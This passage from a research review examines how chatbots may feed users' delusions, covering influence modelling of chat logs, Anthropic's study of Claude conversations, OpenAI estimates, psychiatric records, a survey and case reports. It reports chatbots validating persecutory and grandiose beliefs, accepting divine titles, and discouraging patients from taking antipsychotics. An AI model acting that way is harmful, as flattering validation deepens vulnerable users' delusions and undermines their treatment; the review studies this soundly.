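| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
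| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply but has almost no effect a few turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out weaker but fades more slowly, and after about two more turns it is the larger of the two. Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot's effect as longer-lasting, which is true by comparison, but half of it is gone in less than one turn. Their model therefore gives little support to the idea that one striking message from a chatbot can start a delusion that then grows by itself. It fits much better with the idea that delusions build through steady repetition.

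On average, the strongest influence was that of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This influence multiplied the odds of a delusional message by more than seven in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages. Users' earlier messages had an effect that large on under 3% of their later ones. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3%, so the chatbots' influence on themselves had more chances to build up. The two effects have nearly the same half-life, so persistence is not the main reason for the gap.

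Based on the coefficients, about 7% of a chatbot's messages would be delusional at baseline. After a long unbroken run of delusional messages, the chance that its next one is also delusional would be about 81%, even if the user had stopped writing anything delusional. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has ended. A user who asks a sober question in the middle of a spiral may therefore get another delusional reply.

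This suggests that sycophancy may not be the whole problem, since a chatbot that stopped agreeing with the user could still agree with its own earlier statements. The researchers therefore want developers to test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a false belief, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one. Starting a new conversation should help a user by reducing the influence of the chatbot's earlier statements. The model resets every influence to zero when a conversation ends, which is probably too optimistic for users whose chatbot remembers earlier chats.

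### Prediction and cause

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second model without the chatbot-to-user path. In this one-way version, users can affect the chatbot but it cannot affect them. They then compared how well the two models fitted the logs, using the logarithm of the probability that each assigns to the data:

2 × (−128,698.67 − (−130,192.91)) ≈ 2988

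The full model has three more parameters than the one-way model, so the test has three degrees of freedom. If the extra path had no predictive value, the result would exceed about 16 less than once in a thousand times. A value of 2988 therefore rules out chance, provided the model's assumptions hold. It does not mean that the chatbots' influence was enormous, because even a small improvement in predicting each of about 181,000 user messages adds up to a huge total.

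The result is evidence against the strictest sceptical view, that the chatbot's messages carry no information about what the user will write next, but it does not prove that they changed what the user wrote. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, even for someone who already knows yesterday's weather, but it does not cause the storm. Statisticians call this kind of predictive link Granger causality, and the researchers say it is necessary but not sufficient for a real causal effect.

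Changes in the user's own state could produce the same link. Suppose a man is manic in May and well in June, and both he and the chatbot send many delusional messages in May and hardly any in June. Across the two months, a delusional message from the chatbot would predict one from him, partly because both are more common while he is manic. The model gives each user a baseline that stays the same from month to month, so it cannot separate the effect of an illness that comes and goes from the chatbot's influence.

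Errors in the labels could also make users and chatbots seem to influence each other more than they did. Each label is only yes or no, so a user's hint that falls just short of the threshold is labelled no. If the chatbot then spells out the hint and the user agrees, the analysis attributes the user's agreement to the chatbot's influence, although the user had already hinted at the idea. The labelling model also saw the three preceding messages each time. It was told to use them only to clarify the meaning, but a reply such as "Yes, let's begin" probably looks more delusional after a chatbot's message about resurrection than after one about gardening.

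The influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones is easier to accept as a cause, because the mechanism is known. The model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, most of which it wrote itself, as in Allan Brooks's case. What a person writes also depends on things missing from the logs, such as how they slept, an argument with a spouse or a drug they took.

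## Grandiose, religious and persecutory conversations among ordinary users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with the chatbot Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Unlike the chat logs of 19 harmed users, a random sample can show how common grandiose, religious and persecutory conversations are among other users. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had access to conversations that outside researchers rarely see.

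They were looking for "disempowerment", meaning conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgments or act against their own values. Grandiose and persecutory content falls mostly under false beliefs, which the team calls "reality distortion".

### How a model rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant ones, such as requests to fix code. That left 110,233, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, with phrases that illustrate what people and Claude wrote rather than quote it exactly.

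For reality distortion, the rating depends mainly on Claude's replies. The rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Rating | What Claude does | Example from the rating instructions | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a minor error pass | Calls the timing of 5G towers and COVID "interesting to consider" | About 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief | Agrees that a neighbour may be spying through a smart TV | About 1 in 245 |
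| Severe | Confirms a delusional belief or supplies invented facts | Tells a believer in a global paedophile ring that "many are waking up" | About 1 in 1,300 |

About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076%, were rated severe. The rating depends on how Claude responds, so this is not the rate of delusional conversations. If a user announces that he is a prophet and Claude answers sensibly, the rating is low, but a conversation can be rated severe because Claude praised a scheme for predicting Bitcoin from the phases of the moon. Conversations in which Claude firmly confirmed a plot or a divine identity must therefore make up less than 0.076% of the sample, while those in which a user raised such an idea probably make up more.

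To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Moderate ratings are about five times as common as severe ones, so even occasional errors of one level could inflate the severe figure. The first filter lowers the figure, since in a separate test it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe in at least one of the three categories.

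### Potential distortion and signs of actual distortion

These ratings measure a conversation's potential to mislead someone. If Claude agrees with a user that the neighbours are spying and the user leaves without replying, the conversation has that potential, but nobody knows what the user believed afterwards.

Opus labeled distortion "actualized", the team's term for distortion that actually occurred, only if the text contained evidence of it. For example, the user might declare a new or stronger false belief, or report having acted on one. Saying "That's interesting" did not count. Opus found such evidence in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720.

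Opus looked for these signs in conversations with moderate ratings as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases in which Claude misled the user. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and roughly one in ten of them showed signs that the user had accepted the false belief.

Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is higher, since people who act on a false belief may never return to mention it. The count could also be too high. The team had only a handful of known examples to check it against. Opus was also instructed that "That makes sense" was not enough, but the summary of one group of actual cases lists "this makes so much sense" as a typical remark. The 0.048% figure doesn't measure how often Claude gave somebody a new delusion, because a user who already believes he is under surveillance and thanks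 Claude for confirming it also meets the definition.

In one group of about 50 cases, users acted on such beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages and preparing public announcements. They believed, for example, that a dead person was alive and stalking them, or that intelligence agencies were watching them. Most showed no regret and went on believing.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Many of the conversations in that 8% had nothing to do with delusions. For example, some people asked Claude to write their messages to a partner or to decide who was right in an argument.

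One group of these conversations resembles erotomania, a classic type of delusion. Users asked whether a glance, an emoji or the timing of a text meant that someone loved them, and Claude replied "THIS IS LOVE". A person with this delusion reads a stranger's messages in much the same way, but so do many people with a crush. Opus rated this group only moderate.

### From a tentative question to a closed system

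Severe persecutory conversations typically began with something mundane, such as a technical glitch, a colleague's remark or a coincidence of timing. The user asked Claude for its opinion, often with the words "am I crazy?", and Claude replied "CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN" or "100% certain". The user took this as proof and brought another event. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, the suspicion grew into a plot that might involve relatives, colleagues and intelligence services. By the end, nothing could count against the story. For instance, seeing the same car twice would mean that it was following the user, while not seeing it again would mean that the watchers had changed cars. Claude rarely or inconsistently questioned whether any of this was plausible.

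The grandiose conversations followed a similar course, over roughly 25 to 200 exchanges. Users began with spiritual questions and ended up identifying as prophets, time travellers, "Galactic Commanders" or God. They treated each of Claude's replies as independent confirmation, and many also cited agreement from other chatbots. Worryingly, consulting a second chatbot, which helped to end Allan Brooks's belief, could strengthen someone else's.

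Another group closely matches Brooks's case. In it, users claimed to have explained dark matter or derived the constants of physics, and Claude called the work "GENIUS" and "PhD-LEVEL". Opus rated this group moderate.

Across all 7,200 conversations, Claude distorted reality mostly by validating what users already thought, and seldom by inventing things. In most groups, the beliefs became more extreme as the conversation went on, and users rarely tested them against anything else. The loop theory predicts this pattern, and the evidence comes from real users who weren't selected for having been harmed. It doesn't rule out the sceptics' explanation, because a person who is becoming ill would also bring stranger ideas as the hours passed. The finding about escalation is also indirect. Opus summarised the conversations, a model summarised the groups, and Opus then judged from those group summaries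 whether the beliefs had escalated. The team noticed that the group summaries did not always match the transcripts.

Anthropic concludes that users are "not being passively manipulated" and that they give up their judgment voluntarily, with Claude complying. That seems fair for someone who asks Claude to choose between two job offers, but it fits the persecutory conversations poorly. A frightened person who asks "am I crazy?" is partly looking for validation, but is also asking for a reality check, as Brooks often did. Asking doesn't mean the person has given up their judgment, and a sober answer might have helped.

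### Replies as revelation

To measure authority projection, the team counted only explicit statements that placed the AI above the user. Asking for advice twenty times would not count unless the user also wrote that Claude's judgment was better than their own.

| Rating | Typical statement | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | "you're the expert on this" | About 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | "you know better than me" | About 1 in 8,500 |
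| Severe | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | About 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are more common than moderate ones, probably because a title such as "Master" counts heavily towards a severe rating, and people use such titles in sexual or playful role play as well as in earnest. The team analysed 539 conversations for the role users gave Claude. The most common role was expert or mentor, followed by servant, which the rating was not meant to capture. Owner or master was third, and divine or spiritual authority was fourth.

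In the spiritual cases, users addressed Claude as "goddess", "Lord" or "Archangel Michael" and asked permission to go to sleep. They treated what it said about their chakras and the mission of their souls as needing no verification, and some deferred to it on marriage and career. In a related group, Claude accepted such titles or claimed to have a soul. Other users took the superior role themselves, as the "Keeper" or "spiritual father" who would awaken a conscious being inside the machine. These users combined a belief about the chatbot with a grandiose belief about themselves, much as in several of the logs from harmed users.

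Divination is a more everyday version of the same thing. Users asked Claude to read tarot cards and tell them whether an ex would come back or whether to send a message. Claude gave instructions such as "call tomorrow" and predicted what other people would do, with percentages and dates. Users often returned for another reading before their next decision. Micky Small's appointment on the beach was a prediction of this kind.

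### Telling revelation from ordinary religion

Many people pray, consult a horoscope or draw a tarot card without harm. The rating instructions therefore distinguish between using a practice to reflect and treating it as a factual authority that overrides evidence. "The cards suggest I should be patient" is acceptable. It is a problem if Claude confirms that the cards guarantee an investment, or that a birth chart shows the user should not take a medicine. The instructions also distinguish value judgments, such as "You have cosmic significance", from factual claims, such as telling users that they are literally in contact with a divine consciousness.

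These rules protect people who hold a practice loosely better than they protect sincere believers. Many religious people think that God literally answers them. The psychiatric definition of delusion exempts beliefs that a culture or congregation shares, but the instructions contain no such general exemption. One of their examples of severe distortion is a user who believes she receives instructions from her dead mother, while Claude confirms that the mother's spirit is watching over her and urges her to follow the advice about money. The financial advice is good reason for concern, but the belief that the dead watch over the living is ordinary in much of the world. Opus may therefore have flagged some religious conversations that a priest would find unremarkable.

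Turning away from other sources of guidance may be a better sign of trouble. In one group, people brought Claude their dreams, "angel numbers" and questions about spiritual warfare. Many dismissed human guides, and one described themselves as "above my teachers". Some still prayed or occasionally went to church. A user who has replaced a rabbi or a prayer group with a chatbot may no longer have anyone who might challenge a strange message.

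Some people report a "spiritual awakening" through a chatbot, an experience that falls between ordinary religion and illness. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes these experiences as profound and destabilising, although psychiatry does not recognise them as mental illness. Sims's advice on telling religious experience from illness applies here too, but a transcript usually ends too early to show how the person lived afterwards.

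### Authority, attachment, reliance and vulnerability

Authority projection is one of four "amplifying factors", which the team expected to make distortion more likely but did not count as distortion. The others are attachment (treating Claude as a partner or close friend), reliance (being unable to get through the day without it) and vulnerability (being in distress or crisis). Severe vulnerability was the most common, at about 1 in 300 conversations, followed by severe attachment at 1 in 1,200 and severe reliance at 1 in 2,500.

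Among conversations with at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, the team measured the share that also showed signs of actual disempowerment. That share rose with the severity of all four factors, and most for authority projection and attachment. Vulnerability and reliance were more clearly linked to disempowerment potential. A plausible reading is that people in distress are more likely to have a risky conversation, while those who revere or love the chatbot are more likely to believe what it tells them.

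There are more mundane explanations. Opus rated both the factor and the outcome from the same transcript, so a single sentence like "I trust you completely, you've opened my eyes" can be evidence for both. Long conversations also give people more chances to express devotion and to report what they did. The outcome may even come before the factor, since someone convinced that Claude has revealed their divine mission has a reason to start calling it Lord. The outcome is also broader than delusion, because it includes people who regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them.

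Severe vulnerability was about four times as common as severe potential for reality distortion, so most people who turned to Claude in a crisis did not have a delusion confirmed. Even if every severe distortion had involved a severely vulnerable user, about three-quarters of the conversations with such users would have had no severe distortion.

### Why users liked these conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. About 80% had a thumbs up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and among those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. It was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed regret.

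The difference makes sense. Someone who sends a disastrous message to an ex may realise by the evening that it was a mistake, but someone who now believes that the neighbours are agents will think the chatbot gave them accurate help when other people did not take them seriously. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a conversation of this kind did harm.

People who rate conversations are unusual, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more sceptical reply. The pattern held within each topic, so it isn't just that people who ask about relationships rate more generously than programmers. The pattern matters because developers use people's preferences in training. Using 360 invented conversations, the team tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the replies it scored highest changed the frequency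 of disempowering answers little in either direction, whereas the user ratings alone would suggest an increase.

In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of actual reality distortion reached about 1% that August and then partly declined. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual to be explained by the release alone. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have rated fewer plain mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

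### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

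OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates and accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because its definitions and methods would change. A different figure in a later year would not by itself mean that users' mental health had changed.

OpenAI's 0.07% looks almost identical to the 0.076% for severe reality distortion in Claude, but the resemblance is a coincidence.

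| | Claude study | OpenAI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Claude confirms a delusional belief or invents facts | The user shows possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Counted out of | All conversations in the sample | All users active in a week |
| Rate | 0.076% | 0.07% |

OpenAI's figure includes a manic user even if ChatGPT replies perfectly. Anthropic's would exclude that user, but it may include a healthy user to whom Claude confidently supplies invented facts, whom OpenAI's would leave out.

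The companies' rates also use different units, one counting users and the other conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people each have ten conversations in a week, and seven people show signs of mania in one conversation each. That is 0.07% of users but 0.007% of conversations. If the same seven people showed signs in every conversation, both figures would be 0.07%. Converting one company's rate into the other's therefore requires knowing how such conversations are spread among users.

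The two products also have different users. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, which lowers the overall rate of personal conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. The estimate assumes that Claude's rate holds elsewhere, and they expect rates to vary substantially between companies.

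### What a single conversation leaves out

The Claude study treats each conversation separately. If a user's delusional spiral ran through forty conversations over a month, the sample would include at most one or two of them, and those might show little sign of the delusion. The study also could not determine whether a user who described a plot had believed in it before using Claude, or stopped believing in it the following week.

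Analyses published by AI companies also often answer the companies' own questions, as Anthropic acknowledges. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude data with the same privacy-protecting tool.

More access to transcripts would still not show who became ill. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind. Some psychiatric patients at the highest risk say very little, and someone who asks Claude three short questions about a neighbour may be about to confront him with a knife. Other patients' talk seems detached from reality but they pose no danger to anyone, and someone who tells Claude that he is a starseed may just be enjoying the conversation. Morrin and colleagues propose asking patients to donate their transcripts and, with consent, linking these to health records, so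 that researchers can see which conversations come before a hospital admission, a change of medication or an episode of self-harm.

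## Evidence from psychiatric patients and people at risk of psychosis

Medical records can sometimes show whether a patient was ill before the conversations began, which a transcript cannot. Two teams have searched records for patients whom chatbots may have harmed. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger search, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The team looked for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, then read the notes and discarded accidental matches.

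That left 73 patients. The researchers judged that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. The other 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

| | Chatbot use judged to worsen psychosis (28) | Delusions involving AI, no recorded chatbot use (28) | Neutral chatbot use (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
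| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 8 (29%) | 3 (18%) |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 22 (79%) | 14 (82%) |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 24 (86%) | 16 (94%) |
| Diagnosis of schizophrenia | 7 (25%) | 5 (18%) | 8 (47%) |

### Whether the illness came first

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 were in a first episode, a significantly higher proportion than in either comparison group. Bergson and colleagues called an episode the first if the patient was seeing psychiatric staff about psychotic symptoms for the first time. Symptoms can begin long before that, and most of these patients had some psychiatric history, so the finding doesn't show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Only 3 of the 28 had no record of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode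 had taken some, presumably often for another condition such as depression.

The team also classified the 28 cases using the typology proposed by Torous and colleagues. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, was the object of the delusion in 6 and was a catalyst in a previously healthy person in 3. One case fitted no category. Given these counts, at least seven of the first-episode patients must already have had symptoms that the chatbot then amplified.

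In most of these patients, the illness seems to have come first, as the sceptics expect. But the researchers read the same notes as describing a chatbot that made the illness worse, which counts against the stronger sceptical claim that a chatbot only gives a delusion its theme. Neither conclusion is firm, because the researchers had no chat logs and relied on what clinicians had written after the event. That may be why they found no case of a chatbot as co-author, since they would have needed to see what the chatbot wrote to recognise one.

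Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, has an explanation for the high share of first episodes. She told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just starting find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers", so they may be especially open to a chatbot's interpretation. Someone who has had schizophrenia for twenty years already has a diagnosis and probably a doctor to call.

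The difference may also come from how the notes were written. A clinician meeting a patient for the first time takes a full history and asks the family what changed in recent weeks, so nights spent using ChatGPT would come up. Neutral use, such as asking for recipes, is more likely to be recorded for a long-term patient, and nearly half of the patients with neutral use had schizophrenia. Age explains less of the difference, at least in that comparison, because the two groups had similar median ages.

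The 28 patients with AI-themed delusions and no recorded chatbot use may fit the sceptics' prediction that some people will develop delusions about AI without ever talking to a chatbot. But some of these patients may have used chatbots without anyone recording it.

Of the 28 cases in which chatbot use seemed to worsen psychosis, 24 were recorded after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this model was known to be sycophantic. But the number of recorded cases would probably have risen with a less flattering model too, because many more people were using chatbots by then and clinicians began hearing about the problem in the news in 2025.

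### The Danish records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who first suggested in 2023 that chatbots might set off delusions, carried out the other search with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen. They used records from the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, staff there wrote more than ten million notes about nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The team searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

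The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them all and agreed on 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have been harmful. The most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. In six, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders used it to fixate on calories. A few others had worsening mania or used the chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

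Delusions therefore account for fewer than a third of the possible harms. For example, a chatbot that is always willing to count calories could worsen an eating disorder. This differs from the usual accounts of cosmic missions or persecution, and it can happen without the chatbot writing anything false.

The team also found 32 patients who had used a chatbot constructively, to understand their symptoms, for something like talk therapy or for company. Another 20 used one to organise practical tasks. Staff write down what matters for treatment, so a chatbot that encourages someone to starve is much more likely to appear in the notes than one that helps someone plan the week. The counts therefore don't show that chatbots harm patients about as often as they help them.

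Østergaard argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The university also reports that notes about possible harm became more common over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. His advice to be careful is reasonable, since a patient with schizophrenia loses little by following it. But the study is weak evidence that chatbots cause harm, because it did not compare patients who used chatbots with similar patients who didn't. Some of the 38 patients might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot.

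### Why the notes miss cases

A case could appear in either study only if the patient reached a clinic, someone mentioned the chatbot, and a staff member wrote it down using a word the researchers searched for. The Danish team found chatbots mentioned in the records of only about one patient in 430.

The figure is much higher when a clinic asks patients directly. For *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, between October 2025 and March 2026 whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had. Of the 197 users who answered a further question, 121 had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, and about two-thirds of those found it unhelpful. Most of the clinic's patients did not have psychosis, and the Danish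 records end earlier, when fewer people used chatbots. Even so, a difference of more than a hundredfold must be due largely to Danish patients who were never asked about chatbot use.

Patients may also mention the chatbot without saying what they discuss with it. Kahlon and colleagues point out that in some reported cases the doctor knew about the chatbot but not what the patient had told it. A note such as "uses ChatGPT in the evenings" could describe a patient who plans meals with it or one who tells it he is the Messiah.

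Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians ask one patient in ten about chatbots, and half of those who have a problem with them say so. If no patient mentions a problem without being asked, the notes will record one in twenty of the actual cases.

For this reason, the Vanderbilt rate of 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700, does not measure how often chatbots worsen psychosis among Vanderbilt's patients, and it is even less informative about the general population. People in psychiatric care are more likely than others to be psychotic, which would make the rate higher than in the general population, but the unrecorded cases make it lower, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

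Bergson and colleagues divided the 28 cases by everyone who had received mental health care, although they describe the resulting rate as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. Dividing by only the patients with a psychotic disorder would give a higher rate. The researchers also think their rate fits OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07%, but the two figures measure such different things that a match means little.

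### Young adults at higher risk

For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, around the age when psychotic disorders often begin. They ran the survey in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed 952 responses after excluding people who skipped too many questions or failed attention checks.

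The study measured risk with a 21-item questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing they are. It classed the 267 people (28%) who scored at least 20 as being at elevated risk. Such a score is a screening result that would justify a proper assessment, and far fewer than 28% of young adults go on to develop psychosis.

Similar shares of people at elevated risk (about 90%) and other people (88%) had tried generative AI, but the two groups used it differently.

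| Among people who had used generative AI | Elevated risk (241) | Low risk (605) |
|---|---|---|
| Used it several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Started six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Usually spent more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Considered an AI system a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Considered one a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Considered one a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% |

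All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for session length. The best-known cases involve very long sessions, but the survey's longest category began at 30 minutes, so a 40-minute chat would fall in the same category as Allan Brooks's 14-hour days. The survey links higher risk to frequent use, but it cannot show whether very long sessions matter.

Higher risk scores were also more strongly correlated with using AI for emotional support than with using it for learning or routine tasks. The correlation was 0.33 for emotional support and about 0.15 for each of the other two uses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But just over half of the people who used AI several times a day (60 of 113) were in the low-risk group.

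Buck and Maheux then asked users how far they agreed with 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Depending on the statement, 13.3% to 30.7% of users at elevated risk agreed, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of the rest.

| Statement (shortened) | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI can reveal that I am special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI has shown me how others try to control my actions | 25.3% | 6.1% |
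| AI helps me understand secret messages meant only for me | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| I have discovered hidden truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| Someone is using AI to secretly monitor me specifically | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Grandiose and persecutory ideas were both common among psychiatric patients and people at risk of psychosis, whereas grandiose themes dominate in news reports and the chat logs of harmed users. These published cases may understate how common persecutory conversations are, because someone who privately asks ChatGPT about a suspicious neighbour is unlikely to contact a journalist.

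The percentages probably overestimate how many people had delusions. The most widely endorsed statement was that AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which some people might hold as a political opinion. Someone who has asked a chatbot how advertisers influence shoppers could truthfully agree that AI has shown them how others try to control their actions. The answers came from an online form, so no clinician could ask people what they meant.

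The two questionnaires also overlap. One covers unusual and suspicious thoughts, and the other covers such thoughts involving AI, so people who have them will tend to score high on both. The correlation of 0.40 would be positive even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The risk score also rises with distress, and distressed people have a reason to seek comfort from a chatbot several times a day. Anxiety or loneliness could therefore explain some of the link between risk and heavy use.

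Buck and Maheux say their survey cannot show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. It does show that many young people who are already having strange or frightening experiences discuss them with a chatbot. The chatbot's replies therefore matter even if it never causes a delusion in a healthy person.

### Three patients

Case reports provide detail that large studies lack. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and ADHD. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o. At some point she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

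She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" her brother and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and wrote that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him.

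In this case, the conversation came before the full delusion, and the chat logs show that ChatGPT encouraged it at each stage, although she already had the idea when she started the chat. Pierre and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT clearly helped the delusion to form, but list her mood disorder, the stimulant, the lack of sleep and her self-described tendency towards magical thinking as other possible contributors.

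ChatGPT is a less likely cause in the case of drug-induced mania that Shah and Morrin report. The patient, who had no psychiatric history, had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He had used AI at home and at work for years without trouble.

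The transcript he gave them, which begins after he had taken the drugs, shows how GPT-4o responded to a manic user. It offered some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. It also told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and suggested ways to promote his revelations. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight. It treated his question as a sign that he had kept his, although a patient can wonder whether he is ill and still be ill.

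The clearest of the possible harms occurred at the hospital. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that doctors had just prescribed, and he refused it. People with mania often refuse medication without a chatbot's encouragement, but this patient cited a chatbot's advice as a reason at the time. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act because he was too unwell to consent to admission. He later agreed to take the drug.

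*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a similar problem in a 19-year-old man who was already psychotic when he began using a chatbot heavily. He believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had barely improved. By then he was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me". The chatbot agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

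His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection so that he no longer had to decide each day whether to take his medication. They explained how chatbots come to agree with their users, rather than arguing with him about whether Noah was right. They also helped him delete the chat history, turn off the memory and join a support group for social anxiety. Over about three months his conviction weakened, and he became disappointed with Noah for misleading him.

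He improved in step with the injections, so the medication probably explains most of his improvement. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the case a "vignette" and a "scenario", which leaves some doubt about how closely it follows one real patient. If the account is accurate, the chatbot may have prolonged the illness by interfering with treatment, though it did not start it. This kind of harm is more ordinary than a delusional spiral, and a doctor can check for it by asking about missed doses.

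### What a relapse can show

The woman who had looked for her brother was using ChatGPT again when she relapsed, three months after leaving hospital. This sequence resembles a rechallenge, a test doctors sometimes use when they suspect that a drug has caused a reaction. They stop the drug, wait for the reaction to fade, and give the drug again. If the reaction returns each time and nothing else has changed, the drug is probably responsible. Almost everything else had changed in her case, so we can't draw the same conclusion about ChatGPT.

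| | Before the first episode | During treatment in hospital | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Long overnight sessions with GPT-4o | Not reported | Extensive conversations, later with GPT-5 |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Gradually reduced | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |
| Sleep | Severely short | Medication for sleep when needed | Short again after air travel |

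At least four other explanations fit the relapse as well as the theory that the chatbot caused her psychosis. The order of events points more towards lack of sleep, because she had already gone back to ChatGPT and the stimulant before she travelled, and the delusions returned only after she had lost sleep. Lack of sleep may have caused the relapse only in combination with one of the other factors, since most people who take a long flight don't become psychotic.

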